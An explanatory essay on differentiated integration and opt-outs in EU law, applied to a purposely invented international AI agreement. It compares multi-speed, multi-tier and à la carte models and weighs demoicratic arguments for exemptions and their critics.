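# Differentiated Integration and Opt-Outs in International AI Agreements

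## What differentiated integration is and why it matters for AI agreements

Differentiated integration is an arrangement in which some rules of a union or treaty system bind only some of its members at a given time. The best-known case is the 27-member European Union (EU). Denmark belongs to the EU but has kept its own currency, while most other members use the euro. Norway is not an EU member but takes part in the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. Ireland is an EU member but stays outside Schengen. Such arrangements matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to negotiate over what AI systems may do, and they disagree about much of it.

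### The consent problem

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. A commentary on Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the 1969 treaty about how treaties work) traces that rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, calls the resulting difficulty "the consent problem". Any state can refuse any proposed rule, so a rule that would leave most states better off and a few worse off does not pass unless its supporters compensate the losers. Even a state that likes the proposal has a reason to hold out for a concession. Negotiators often win over reluctant states by weakening the text. Agreement gets harder to reach as more states take part, and as they differ more in values, wealth and technical means.

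There are still two serious arguments for requiring each state's consent. No world police force enforces international law, so governments may ignore a rule that others impose on them. Asking each state also filters out some harmful rules. Guzman accepts both arguments but thinks international lawyers give them too much weight. Developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property because membership required it, and many then complied badly, so a signature is weak evidence that a state is willing to comply. The ban on war crimes is also worth having if it prevents some of them, however often soldiers break it.

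Guzman's remedy is to give more weight to non-binding norms that international organisations and tribunals issue without every state's consent. Differentiated integration still requires states to consent, but lets them consent to different obligations.

### AI value regimes, and an imaginary one

An AI value regime is a set of shared commitments between states about what AI systems may, must and must not do. At the end of 2026, parts of such a regime exist in several legal forms. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first binding treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories, one ratification (the EU's)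 and no date of entry into force. The EU also has its own law, the AI Act of 2024. Governments have issued declarations at AI summits, and the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no binding duties. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for talks between governments.

An invented agreement is easier to reason about than any of these. The one below is purely an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It has six commitments:

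- (a) A human being decides on any launch of nuclear weapons.
- (b) Developers test the most capable AI models, and secure them against theft, before releasing them.
- (c) AI-made content carries a label.
- (d) Police do not use live facial recognition in public, meaning software that checks the faces of passers-by against a list as they walk past a camera.
- (e) Governments restrict companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, for children.
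- (f) Members pay into joint research on AI safety.

Suppose thirty governments negotiate over this text, and most of them like most of it. One relies on live facial recognition to find wanted people and will not accept (d). Another regards children's use of chatbots as a matter for parents and rejects (e). A third, much poorer than the rest, objects to nothing on the list but has no laboratory that could run the tests in (b) and no money for (f).

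### Thin for all, deep for a few, or different for different members

If all thirty states must sign one text, each objection removes or weakens a commitment. The resulting agreement includes every state but contains only (a), (c) and perhaps a sentence encouraging states to test their models where feasible.

The twenty-seven governments without objections could instead sign all six commitments among themselves. That agreement would be deep, but it would not bind the other three governments at all, even to the rule on nuclear launches that they were ready to accept.

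Differentiated integration is the remaining option. All thirty join and accept a core, the commitments required of every member. Beyond the core, the government that wants its cameras stays out of (d), the government that leaves chatbots to parents stays out of (e), and the poor country gets extra years to meet (b) and pays a smaller share under (f). The drawback is that members no longer have the same obligations to one another. Governments also still have to decide what belongs in the core. If enough of them object to enough commitments, a differentiated agreement can have more signatories than the first one but require just as little of them.

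Many scholars have treated the choice between a shallow agreement for all and a deep one for few as nearly unavoidable. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced that belief to the assumption that all members of an agreement must accept the same policy. Suppose eleven states pollute the same body of water, ranked by how much each would like to emit, with state 1 wanting to emit the least. If all eleven choose a single limit by majority vote, state 6's preferred limit wins because state 6 is in the middle. If only states 1 to 5 form the agreement, state 3's preferred limit wins. That limit is much stricter, but the other six states have made no commitment. Under unanimity, a single limit would have to leave even state 11 better off than it would be with no agreement.

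The trade-off arises because all members share one limit. In Gilligan's model, a state proposes a list of members with a separate limit for each, and the deal takes effect once every invited state accepts. Adding a reluctant state then does not loosen anyone else's terms, so the trade-off disappears, and a broad agreement can even be deeper than a narrow one. Some real treaties work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, set different emission levels for different countries. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later paper on the world trade system, reports that the few statistical tests comparing agreements have found little support for the trade-off.

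This result supports differentiated agreements, but it supports tailoring the size of a duty to each member more strongly than it supports letting members opt out. Every member in Gilligan's model still cuts its pollution by some amount, whereas a state that opts out of (d) accepts no ban on live facial recognition at all. Commitment (f) fits the model well, since contributions can be any size, and negotiators could scale the duties in (b) to the size of a country's AI industry. It is hard to see how they could scale down (a).

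Letting members opt out matters more when their choices affect other countries. An externality is an effect, good or bad, that one state's choice has on others who had no say in it. Guzman gives the example of a state that pollutes a river before it flows into the next country. Without an agreement between the two, the upstream state may well be breaking no rule, even though its pollution harms people downstream.

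Free-riding means benefiting from others' commitments without accepting those commitments. It is possible only where members cannot keep the benefits to themselves. Gilligan points out that a government can charge its treaty partners lower tariffs than it charges everyone else, but it cannot emit one quantity of ozone-destroying chemicals toward its partners and another toward the rest of the world. In the imaginary agreement, if members published the research funded under (f), states that had paid nothing could read it too.

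### How the European Union is built

The EU rests on treaties between its member states, and it can pass laws only in the areas where those treaties authorise it to, as the European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains. Changing the treaties is deliberately hard. *Revision of EU treaties*, on the EU's online law database EUR-Lex, explains that all member states must agree to a change, and that it applies only once every one of them has ratified it. Ratification is a state's final, formal consent, usually given after a vote in parliament and in some countries after a referendum. The consent problem therefore applies in full to treaty changes, because one government or electorate can stop the other 26.

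Ordinary EU laws work differently. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes them. The Council, where national ministers sit, and the elected European Parliament then jointly adopt most of them, as the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes. Some, including the AI Act, are regulations, which apply directly and in the same way in every member state. Others are directives, which set a result and let each state choose how to reach it.

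Governments can be outvoted on such laws and are still bound by them. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, ministers adopt about 80 per cent of EU legislation by a method that requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. At least four states must combine to block a law.

Whether a people should accept being outvoted in this way depends on who outvotes them. A demos (plural demoi) is a people that governs itself. Its members accept majority decisions partly because they see the majority as fellow citizens and expect to be in the majority another time.

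A demoicracy is a political order in which several peoples govern together without merging into one. If the EU is a demoicracy, then the support of most Europeans does not by itself settle whether a law should apply in Denmark when most Danes oppose it.

### Opt-outs and protocols

An opt-out is a member's legally recognised right not to take part in a rule or policy that binds the others. EUR-Lex's *Opting out* describes it as a way of "avoiding an overall stalemate", and the timing of the best-known cases fits that description. Governments bargain for opt-outs mainly when the EU treaties are about to change, because each can then demand something in return for not vetoing the change. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023), in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, treat as the prototype Denmark's exemptions from the Maastricht Treaty of 1993, which created the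 path to the euro. They judge that without opt-outs the sceptical members would probably have prevented the EU from taking on matters such as money and border control. That is plausible, though nobody can observe how the negotiations would have gone without opt-outs.

Opt-outs also change who decides on a policy. The Council applies its voting thresholds only to the participating states, so a state that has opted out is not bound by the policy's rules but has no vote on them.

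The legal text of an opt-out often sits in a protocol, but a protocol can also add duties. In general treaty practice, according to the glossary of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a protocol is a further agreement attached to an existing treaty, which states must sign and ratify separately. The UN Treaty Collection gives the example of an optional protocol, through which some parties to a treaty take on duties beyond those in the treaty, creating a "two-tier system". The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals, adds specific duties to a more general convention of 1985. An EU protocol, by contrast, forms part of the founding treaties, and every member state ratifies it, including the protocols that exempt one or two states from duties the others have. An example is EUR-Lex's *Protocol (No 21) on the position of the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2016), which concerns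 EU law on justice and home affairs and still names the UK, although the UK has since left the EU.

Applying Europe's experience to AI requires care. Guzman treats the EU as an exception to the consent problem because its members set up procedures that can bind them without each one's further consent. A worldwide AI agreement would start without a Council, a Parliament or majority voting, and a government that disliked the terms could refuse to join. The closest European parallel is therefore negotiation over treaty change, which any state can still veto. Opt-outs from ordinary EU laws are a weaker guide, since the governments that obtained them were already members and often could not have blocked the law alone.

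Opt-outs from ordinary laws are common, though. *Opting out from European Union legislation* (Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the EU's official journal to record every provision from 1958 to 2012 that exempted at least one member state from a rule valid for the rest. It counts only exemptions written into law, not cases where a government ignored a law it was supposed to apply. Of 4,456 new laws, 752 (17 per cent) exempted at least one member. The exemptions were mostly narrow, appearing in 2,052 of the 58,439 articles in those laws, or under 4 per cent. The share of new laws with exemptions showed no lasting upward trend over the five decades, although the Union grew from six members to 27.

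The researchers see two main reasons for exemptions: some states are unwilling to adopt a policy, and others are unable to, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost. In the imaginary agreement, the government with the cameras is unwilling and the poor country is unable.

In the treaties themselves, Schimmelfennig and Tekin counted 61 exemptions in force in 2023, the fewest since the EU's eastward enlargement of 2004 and 2007. They count one exemption per state per policy, so Denmark's exemption from the monetary union is a single entry even though it touches many treaty articles. Neither count measures how important an exemption is. Duttle and colleagues warn that staying out of the single currency may matter far more than an exemption from rules on declaring types of waste bound for landfill, but their tables give every exemption the same weight.

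## Three models: multi-speed, multi-tier and à la carte

Exemptions from a treaty can follow three patterns. In the multi-speed model, they belong to states that are slowly catching up with the rest. In the multi-tier model, they belong to a lasting outer group, and in the à la carte model, to governments that each chose what suited them. The 61 exemptions that Schimmelfennig and Tekin found in the EU treaties could fit any of these models, since the count alone doesn't show which one applies. Two AI agreements with the same number of exemptions could therefore work quite differently.

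### Time, space and matter

The standard classification comes from Alexander Stubb, who worked on EU treaty negotiations at Finland's foreign ministry. In *A Categorization of Differentiated Integration*, Stubb (1996) sorted the models by time, space and matter (policy area). In *Flexible integration and the Amsterdam Treaty*, Stubb (1999) put the number of English terms for such arrangements at 37 or more.

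Multi-speed integration separates members by time. They all pursue the same objectives, but those that are willing and able go first and the rest follow. The usual EU example is the transition period for a new member. Finland, for example, got extra time on environmental rules, farming and duty-free goods. Everyone is meant to end up under the same law, but this takes time, and there is a risk that some states never adopt it. Stubb thought that risk minimal, judging by earlier transition periods. His optimism fits transitions with a fixed end better than the single currency. Sweden has no legal opt-out from the euro, yet it was outside the euro when he wrote and still is.

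Stubb calls separation by space "variable geometry", a lasting division between a more integrated group and the others. He includes "two-tier" and "multi-tier" in this category, which corresponds to the multi-tier model here. In 1985 the European groups were nested. Five states signed the Schengen agreement on open borders. The same five, with Italy and Britain, made up the Western European Union, a defence organisation, and all seven belonged to the ten-member European Community. Tiers let willing states go ahead without waiting for reluctant ones, but the division may be permanent.

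Stubb's term is looser than "multi-tier" in that his groups may overlap without one containing the other. In today's EU, for example, Ireland uses the euro but is outside Schengen, while Sweden is in Schengen but does not use the euro, so neither is simply a tier above the other.

À la carte integration separates members by subject matter. Each state chooses which policies to take part in, and all share only a minimum of common objectives. Britain's exemption from the social policy rules agreed at Maastricht is a classic case. A smaller one is Sweden's permission to keep using snus, a form of tobacco that is illegal elsewhere in the EU. According to Stubb, the negotiators thought they needed the votes of Sweden's snus users to win the referendum on joining. An exemption like this removes one objection without changing the rest of the agreement. In Stubb's view, though, such opt-outs usually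 undermine the common rules and objectives, which a multi-speed arrangement preserves.

The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf coined "Europe à la carte" in a 1979 lecture, and Stubb thinks later writers have misread him. Dahrendorf wanted a small core of decisions common to everyone, such as a budget and a customs union, with more freedom elsewhere. He also expected that this freedom would usually lead to common policies in the end.

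### The participation table

The models are easier to compare in a table with a row for each state and a column for each commitment. A cell contains 1 if the commitment binds the state and 0 if it does not. An agreement that binds every state to every commitment has a 1 in every cell.

In a multi-speed agreement, every state must eventually take on every commitment. Each 0 in the table has a date on which it becomes a 1, and these dates can differ by state and by commitment.

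In a multi-tier agreement, for any two states, the commitments of one include all the commitments of the other. This is equivalent to putting the commitments in a single order and letting each state accept them from the first up to some point. With six commitments, a state can accept any number from zero to six, in order, which gives seven possible positions.

In the à la carte model, each of the six cells in a row can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so a state has 2⁶ = 64 possible positions. For four states together, this allows 64⁴, or nearly 16.8 million, different tables, compared with 7⁴ = 2,401 under a fixed order of tiers.

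A core of commitments that every member must accept quickly narrows the gap between tiers and a menu. If the core contains two of the six commitments, tiers leave 5 possible positions and a menu leaves 16. If it contains four, tiers leave 3 and a menu leaves 4. The size of the core may therefore matter more than the choice between tiers and a menu.

### Four states and six commitments

Four governments from the imaginary agreement serve as examples. A willing state accepts all six commitments, the camera state rejects (d), the chatbot state rejects (e), and the poor state cannot yet carry out (b) or (f).

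For the multi-tier version, suppose the negotiators choose the order (a), (c), (b), (f), (e), (d), and each state accepts the items in that order until it reaches one it refuses or cannot do.

| Model | State | (a) Nuclear launch | (b) Testing and security | (c) Labels | (d) Facial recognition | (e) Chatbots | (f) Research funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-speed | Willing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
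| Multi-speed | Camera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 until year 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-speed | Chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 until year 5 | 1 |
| Multi-speed | Poor | 1 | 0 until year 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 until year 10 |
| Multi-tier | Willing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-tier | Camera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-tier | Chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-tier | Poor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| À la carte | Willing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
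| À la carte | Camera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| À la carte | Chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| À la carte | Poor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the day of signature, the multi-speed and à la carte versions have zeros in the same four cells and differ only in their dates. The multi-tier version has seven zeros, three of them for commitments that the state would have accepted. Reordering the commitments cannot raise the multi-tier total for these four states above 17 ones, compared with 20 under free choice.

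The poor state does best under multi-speed. It has the same standing as the others, ten years to build a laboratory, and a good argument for assistance, since its partners want it to meet the deadline. Under multi-tier, it is in the bottom tier with two commitments, although it was ready for four. À la carte spares it the cost of (b) and (f), but then nobody has a particular reason to help it take them on later.

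Multi-speed is the worst of the three models for the camera state. The state would have to promise to switch off its cameras in year 5, and extra time does not help a government that does not want to switch them off at all. It might refuse to sign, or sign and count on an extension. Both à la carte and multi-tier let it keep the cameras permanently, but multi-tier does so without any other disadvantage only because the negotiators happened to put (d) last. If they had put it third, the camera state would have had to stop after (a) and (c).

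The chatbot state has the same problem with dates, and tiers disadvantage it more. Because (e) comes before (d), its objection to (e) also excludes it from (d). It can still ban live facial recognition at home, but it has no right under the treaty to expect other states to do the same.

The willing state takes on all six commitments under every model, so the models differ for it only in which other states join each one. Under multi-speed, three other states share every commitment with it after ten years, if they keep their word. Under multi-tier, it is the only party to (d), so there is hardly an agreement on (d) at all. Under à la carte, every commitment has at least three parties from the first day, which looks like the best result on paper. But that result depends on each state refusing only what it really objects to, and nothing would stop the camera state from also dropping (f) to save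 money.

### Monitoring, bargaining and trust

In a multi-tier agreement, an inspector can look up everything a state has agreed to from one number between 0 and 6. The inspector needs only thirty numbers for thirty states, whereas an à la carte agreement requires 180 entries, because each state accepts or rejects six obligations individually. A multi-speed agreement adds deadlines to track. Somebody has to check in year 10 whether the poor state's laboratory works, and decide what happens if it does not.

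The choice of model also affects bargaining. Tiers bundle commitments together, so a state that wants to take part in (f) must first accept (b). That gives the willing state some leverage, but it also gives governments a reason to fight over the order of the commitments, and six commitments can be ordered in 720 ways. A menu avoids that fight, but governments can no longer make deals by making one commitment a condition of another. Stubb adds that transition periods normally run on the common EU budget, while participants in the other two models usually pay for the policy themselves. Negotiations over commitment (f) would be mostly about the budget.

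Two states owe each other only the commitments both have accepted, shown by the columns in which both have a 1. In a multi-tier agreement, these are all the commitments the lower-tier state has accepted. In an à la carte agreement, there may be very few. A state that accepts (a), (b) and (c) shares no obligations with one that accepts (d), (e) and (f), though the two are equally committed on paper. Shared obligations matter more for some commitments than for others. A government can label AI-made content without much caring whether its neighbours do, but it may hesitate to hold back its own developers for safety tests if a rival does not do the same. In a multi-speed agreement, trust depends on whether the dates are believable, and each postponement makes the next date less so.

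### Speed, tier or menu: the quarrel over names

Governments argue about these labels because each implies something different about what members owe one another. "Multi-speed" implies that all members are moving toward the same commitments, "multi-tier" that some members rank above others, and "à la carte" that each member owes only what it has chosen to accept.

The best-known quarrel began on 1 September 1994, when Wolfgang Schäuble, who led the German Christian Democrats in parliament, and Karl Lamers, their foreign policy spokesman, presented the CDU/CSU paper *Überlegungen zur europäischen Politik* ("Reflections on European policy"). They feared that the Union would loosen into little more than a free-trade area, since institutions built for six members would soon have to serve 16. They proposed a "firm core" of five or six countries, with Germany and France at its centre and Belgium,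 the Netherlands and Luxembourg alongside. They used "core" to mean a group of states rather than a set of commitments.

The core countries would take part in every policy, and other members could not veto their further integration. Any member willing and able to join them could do so. Schäuble and Lamers presented the core as a way to reconcile deeper integration with a larger membership, and they warned against a "Europe à la carte". They also wrote of "variable geometry" and "several speeds" as if these were one method. In the participation table, their plan falls between the multi-speed and multi-tier models, because the states outside the core have zeros with no dates attached but may still join. Which model it more closely resembles depends on how many of them eventually do.

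States outside the proposed core saw it as a tier. Stubb records that Italy, a founding member that the paper left out, objected most strongly. An Irish minister, Tom Kitt, rejected both a slower speed and a lower tier, saying that Ireland was not interested in any "slow lane or outer circle or lower tier". Britain's prime minister, John Major, also opposed a hard core, although he had been arguing for a more flexible Union. His government wanted to be able to stay out of policies, but feared that France and Germany wanted to use flexibility to go ahead without Britain.

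Over the next two years, according to Stubb, the wording softened from "hard core" to "differentiated integration", then to "flexible integration", and finally to "closer cooperation", the phrase used in the treaty. The suspicion remained. The Jacques Delors Institute (2015) reported that Greece's prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, objected that year to a "two-speed Eurozone" in which a powerful core would impose austerity on the rest. Although he used the word "speed", he was objecting to unequal rank among the members.

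The European Commission's *White Paper on the Future of Europe* (2017) set out five scenarios for 2025, from concentrating on the single market to doing much more together. It called the differentiated scenario "Those who want more do more" and did not use the terms multi-speed, multi-tier or à la carte. In this scenario, groups of willing states go further on matters such as defence, taxation or policing, and the others may join over time. For example, 12 states harmonise their rules for internet-connected cars, 21 extend similar labour rights to workers, and six buy a military drone together. The six need not be among the 12, so the result could be à la carte integration.

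The European Commission also listed the drawbacks: citizens' rights would start to depend on where they lived, decisions would become more complex, and people would question who was accountable for what. The scenario still proved popular. Schmuck, in *Das Weißbuch der Kommission zur Zukunft Europas*, found that it drew special interest in the debate that followed.

By 2026 the argument had widened to include countries outside the EU. In *Europe from Scratch* (2026), a collection that Richard Youngs edited for the think tank Carnegie Europe, eleven experts describe how they would design a European order from nothing. One question was whether it should be uniform or differentiated. The introduction describes a mismatch between EU membership and the need to cooperate, because one or two governments inside the EU can obstruct the rest, while some countries outside it share the majority's aims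 on matters such as the defence of Ukraine. This is a dispute over which states the participation table should include.

Enlargement makes the dispute pressing. In *EU enlargement decision-making must change to avoid failure* (The New Union Post, 2026), Andrew Duff urged the Commission to propose treaty change because the Union was not ready for new members. At the end of November, Müller, Plottka and colleagues (2026), in *Das europapolitische Quartett*, discussed recent official documents that had mostly restated familiar options. Manuel Müller complained that the Commission, the Council and the heads of government were passing responsibility for internal reform to one another. In the meantime, candidate countries could join some EU policies before they become members, an approach called gradual integration. Bechev (2026), in *How the EU’s Single Market Could Unlock Enlargement*, treats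 this as a possible but uncertain answer. A candidate that accepts such an offer without a date for membership cannot know whether it will become a full member later, as in the multi-speed model, or remain in a lower tier, as in the multi-tier model.

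## The argument from the consent of peoples

Negotiators usually defend opt-outs on the practical ground that a treaty might fail without them. Some political theorists argue that fairness between peoples can also require opt-outs. If so, a state that stays outside a commitment is not necessarily a slow or second-class member. In *A demoicratic justification of differentiated integration in a heterogeneous EU*, Bellamy and Kröger (2017) reject the older assumption that exemptions are temporary and that all members should end up with the same policies. They argue that many exemptions are fair responses to economic, social and cultural differences.

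The argument has four steps:

1. Peoples are the units that authorise common rules. Each people has to consent to a rule it will share with others, and a majority of all their citizens counted together cannot consent on its behalf.
2. Peoples differ reasonably in their values and circumstances, so some will want a given rule and others will not.
3. A single rule for everyone then leads to one of two bad results. Either a majority imposes the rule on peoples that rejected it, or every people has a veto and one of them blocks all the others.
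4. Differentiation avoids both results. The peoples that want the rule adopt it, and the rest stay out.

### Why peoples, and which differences count

The claim that peoples authorise common rules comes from the theory of demoicracy. In *The Idea of European Demoicracy*, Nicolaïdis (2013) sees no Europe-wide community in which most citizens would accept the rule of a European majority. She also thinks that a people that consents to share power with others must always be able to withdraw that consent, so she welcomes the right to leave the Union.

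*The Case for Demoicracy in the EU* (Cheneval and Schimmelfennig, 2011) cites figures, now almost two decades old, in which fewer than 15 per cent of the EU's population thought of themselves only or mainly as Europeans, while about 40 per cent identified only with their own nation. Parties, elections and news media were also mostly national.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which representatives of citizens and of peoples choose the rules of a shared order without knowing which country they represent. They argue that these representatives would let each people keep the final say on joining, leaving and changing the basic rules, so each people could veto changes to those rules. If the others find a veto unacceptable, there are three options: the willing peoples make a new treaty, some members leave, or everyone agrees on differentiated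 integration.

Consent alone does not favor differentiation over a new treaty among willing states, since both respect it equally well. The case for preferring differentiation is that it keeps the reluctant state bound by the other rules, such as the one on nuclear launches in the imaginary AI agreement.

The second step also needs a standard for "reasonably", or any refusal would qualify. Bellamy and Kröger (2017) identify three differences that can justify an exemption. Members may have unequal stakes in a decision, as the poor state with no AI laboratory does in the rules on testing. They may have different constitutional norms, which the camera state might invoke for policing and the chatbot state for family life. Or a uniform rule may be unfair because it applies to very different people or organisations. For example, a testing duty written for the largest AI companies could be unfair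 to a small university laboratory.

### The conditions for a fair opt-out

Bellamy and Kröger's later article, *Differentiated integration as a fair scheme of cooperation* (2021), treats the EU as an agreement among peoples and also among individual citizens. An exemption therefore has to be fair to other states and to the people living in them. The article adopts Rawls's standards that rules should be impartial between reasonable ways of life and that everyone who does their part should benefit.

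Bellamy, Kröger and Lorimer (2022), in *Flexible Europe*, turn these ideas into conditions:

- Excluding a state from a policy must not make that state worse off than it is now.
- A state's opt-out must not make the participating states worse off than they are now.
- Neither may erode public goods, such as a clean environment, or common resources, such as fish stocks.
- All members must agree to the exemption when they admit a new member or change the treaties. The alternative is enhanced cooperation, an EU procedure in which at least nine members adopt law for themselves and any other member may decline to join.
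- Participants must consult the outsiders, remain under the common treaty rules and leave the outsiders a prospect of joining later.
- No state may opt out of the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which include democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Nor may it deny people their rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Bellamy and Kröger add that outsiders should have a voice in the policy but no vote on it. They would also reject an opt-out whose only purpose was to gain a competitive advantage. In the imaginary agreement, a government could not refuse commitment (b), on testing and security, just to attract developers who wanted to avoid the tests. But a government with that motive would probably not admit it and could cite national traditions instead.

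The "worse off" conditions are harder to apply to AI than to fish because they compare each state's position with the present. If a state refuses (b) and its developers carry on as before, other countries face the same danger from those developers as now, even if they would be much safer had the state joined. They become worse off than now only if, for example, their own developers spend money on tests and lose business to the untested rival. Read strictly, the conditions would therefore count the lost business but not the danger. An AI agreement would need to compare an opt-out with what would happen if the state took part.

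The theorists disagree about whether these ideas should apply beyond Europe. Bellamy and Kröger see a possible model for other international cooperation. They compare European exemptions with the special treatment that developing countries seek in the World Trade Organization and with the different national contributions under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Nicolaïdis is more cautious, noting that Europe's states were unusually determined to tame their own nationalism and did so under another power's military protection. She also warns that presenting the EU as the world's future recalls the "standards of civilization" of the imperial era. The conditions are probably easier to apply elsewhere than the theory, since a treaty can provide for consultation and later entry without its members forming a demoicracy. But someone would still have to judge whether an opt-out makes others worse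 off, and a new AI agreement would have no equivalent of the EU's court.

### Living under other people's rules

Eriksen (2018), in *Political differentiation and the problem of dominance*, disputes the idea that staying out leaves a people freer. He uses "dominance" to mean subjection to power that nobody has to justify to those under it. He starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when others can interfere in their lives without having to consider their interests. Eriksen thinks freedom requires protection from interference and also institutions through which people help make the laws they live under. When economies and legal systems are closely connected, a state that withdraws from making shared rules is still affected by what the others decide.

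Norwegian voters rejected EU membership in 1994, but the country takes part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area. *Norway's rejection of EU membership has given the country less self-determination* (Eriksen, 2014) notes that the campaign against membership succeeded largely by promising that Norwegians would keep power over their own laws. It argues that they got the opposite, because Norway is now part of the EU in practice but has no influence over it.

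Many Norwegians judge the arrangement more favorably. Græger and Haugevik (2025) report interviews from 2020 and 2021 in which both supporters and critics of the EU called the relationship unequal. Yet the interviewees generally thought that the European Economic Area, together with some 70 bilateral agreements, had served Norway's interests well. This is evidence against the view that Norway made a bad bargain, but it does not answer Eriksen's objection, which concerns citizens' standing as lawmakers. He describes cases like Norway's as self-incurred dominance. If he is right, a people can freely consent to an arrangement that takes away its share in making its own laws.

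Defenders of differentiation can reply that Norway's position differs from that of a member with an opt-out. Denmark, for example, still votes on most EU law and elects members of the European Parliament. Bellamy and Kröger's conditions would also give it a right to be consulted on policies it has opted out of, and bodies representing the whole membership would oversee groups of states that integrate further. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a right to be consulted is much less than the share in lawmaking that Eriksen demands. Giving outsiders a full vote would create the reverse problem, because they could then shape rules they did not have to follow.

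The objection is stronger for some AI commitments than for others. If most large markets required labels on AI-made content under (c), companies might find it cheapest to use one labelling system everywhere, including in countries outside (c) that had no part in designing it. By contrast, little would change in a country outside (d), the ban on live facial recognition by police, when its neighbours stopped using the technology. The poor state is in the weakest position, because by the time it can carry out (b), the others will have spent ten years writing the testing standards. Consulting it during those years would help it a good deal.

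### Harm between insiders and outsiders

Outsiders can also harm insiders, for example by undercutting them or using up a resource that the insiders are trying to protect. The political scientist Christopher Lord has proposed judging differentiated integration by its externalities. In *Fairness for Outsiders*, Heermann, Leuffen and Schüssler (2022) investigated whether citizens judge it this way too, and found that public support for a differentiated policy falls when it harms the states left outside.

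Lord's objection applies to the fourth step of the consent argument. If a people's decision to stay out burdens its neighbours, the neighbours have not consented to that burden, so differentiation still imposes something on peoples without their consent. Bellamy and Kröger accept this, and cite Lord for the view that duties to support public goods and common resources may be stronger than duties to support goods from which a group can exclude outsiders. Their ban on opt-outs that make participants worse off is meant to answer the objection.

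Eriksen (2019) argues in *Contesting Political Differentiation* that only a democratic authority can decide what counts as harm without being arbitrary. This is a serious difficulty for an AI agreement, because its members would disagree about harms as well as values. One government may regard an untested model as a danger to every country, while another regards the alarm as an excuse for protecting foreign companies. A test based on cross-border harm can narrow the list of optional commitments, but someone must still decide what counts as harm.

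### Shelter for governments that dismantle democracy

If peoples may differ in their constitutions, a government that takes control of its courts can present the takeover as a national difference. Hungary and Poland made this kind of argument in their rule-of-law disputes with the EU, insisting that the Union had no single model of democracy. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig would agree that there are several models, but they allow constitutional cultures to differ only within the basic limits of democracy and the rule of law.

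Bellamy and colleagues make the same distinction by allowing no opt-outs from Article 2. A consent-based theory supports this because a government that rigs elections or silences its courts weakens its people's ability to consent to anything. There is also a practical reason, since national courts apply EU law and a court that takes orders from its government is a problem for people and companies from every member state. An AI agreement could have a similar weakness if members relied on each other's safety tests, because one captured testing body would make its country's certificates worthless to all of them.

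The three authors go further and propose using differentiation against such governments. Under "value" differentiated integration, the other members could exclude a backsliding state from Council decisions and restrict its access to EU money. This would stop the government from voting on common rules while it dismantled democracy at home, but it would also leave the country's citizens under EU laws on which their government had no vote, which comes close to the dominance that Eriksen describes. The proposal is easier to defend as a temporary sanction than as a lasting status. It also requires a credible way to decide when a state has backslid far enough to justify it, and governments would be reluctant to give an AI body that power over themselves.

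### What experts and party politicians think

In *The benefits and risks for the EU of ‘differentiated integration’*, Kröger and Loughran surveyed 95 political scientists, legal scholars and sociologists, 68.3 per cent of those they contacted. The experts rated their overall support for differentiated integration, and the importance of eight possible benefits and nine possible risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Average support was 6.27, with 53.7 per cent giving a score of 7 or more and 15.8 per cent giving 3 or less. The average importance was 6.45 for the benefits and 5.07 for the risks.

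In Eastern Europe, 28.6 per cent of experts held a negative view, compared with 12.1 per cent in the West. Only about thirty respondents worked in the East, so the difference amounts to roughly five people. Still, the gap is consistent with the fear, common in newer member states, of ending up in a lower tier.

Supporters and opponents also gave different kinds of reasons. Supporters mostly valued what differentiation does for the EU, with 72 per cent rating deeper integration as a significant benefit and 66 per cent efficient functioning. Among the opponents, who numbered only about fifteen, 73.3 per cent worried about divisions, 42.9 per cent about unequal rights and 28.7 per cent about domination. Kröger and Loughran still see this pattern as a problem for the moral case, since much of the support is practical while many of the objections concern fairness and equality. The survey therefore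 supports the four-step argument less than the headline figure suggests, although 60 per cent of supporters valued the recognition of legitimate diversity.

The sample leaned towards people who study differentiated integration, many of them in EU-funded projects on the subject. Even so, four-fifths thought some policy areas should be closed to exemptions. Of the 69 experts who named such areas, 40 mentioned the single market, 31 fundamental rights and 25 the rule of law. The single market's lead is striking because the theorists treat basic rights and the rule of law as the firmest limit on opt-outs.

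Party politicians were warier than the theorists. For *Is differentiated integration democratic?*, Kröger, Lorimer and Bellamy asked party figures in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Portugal and Romania whether differentiation creates domination and what might prevent it. Most thought it did not create domination and saw few problems in letting unwilling states stay out. A Portuguese interviewee found it acceptable for some countries to stop, as long as they did not block the others.

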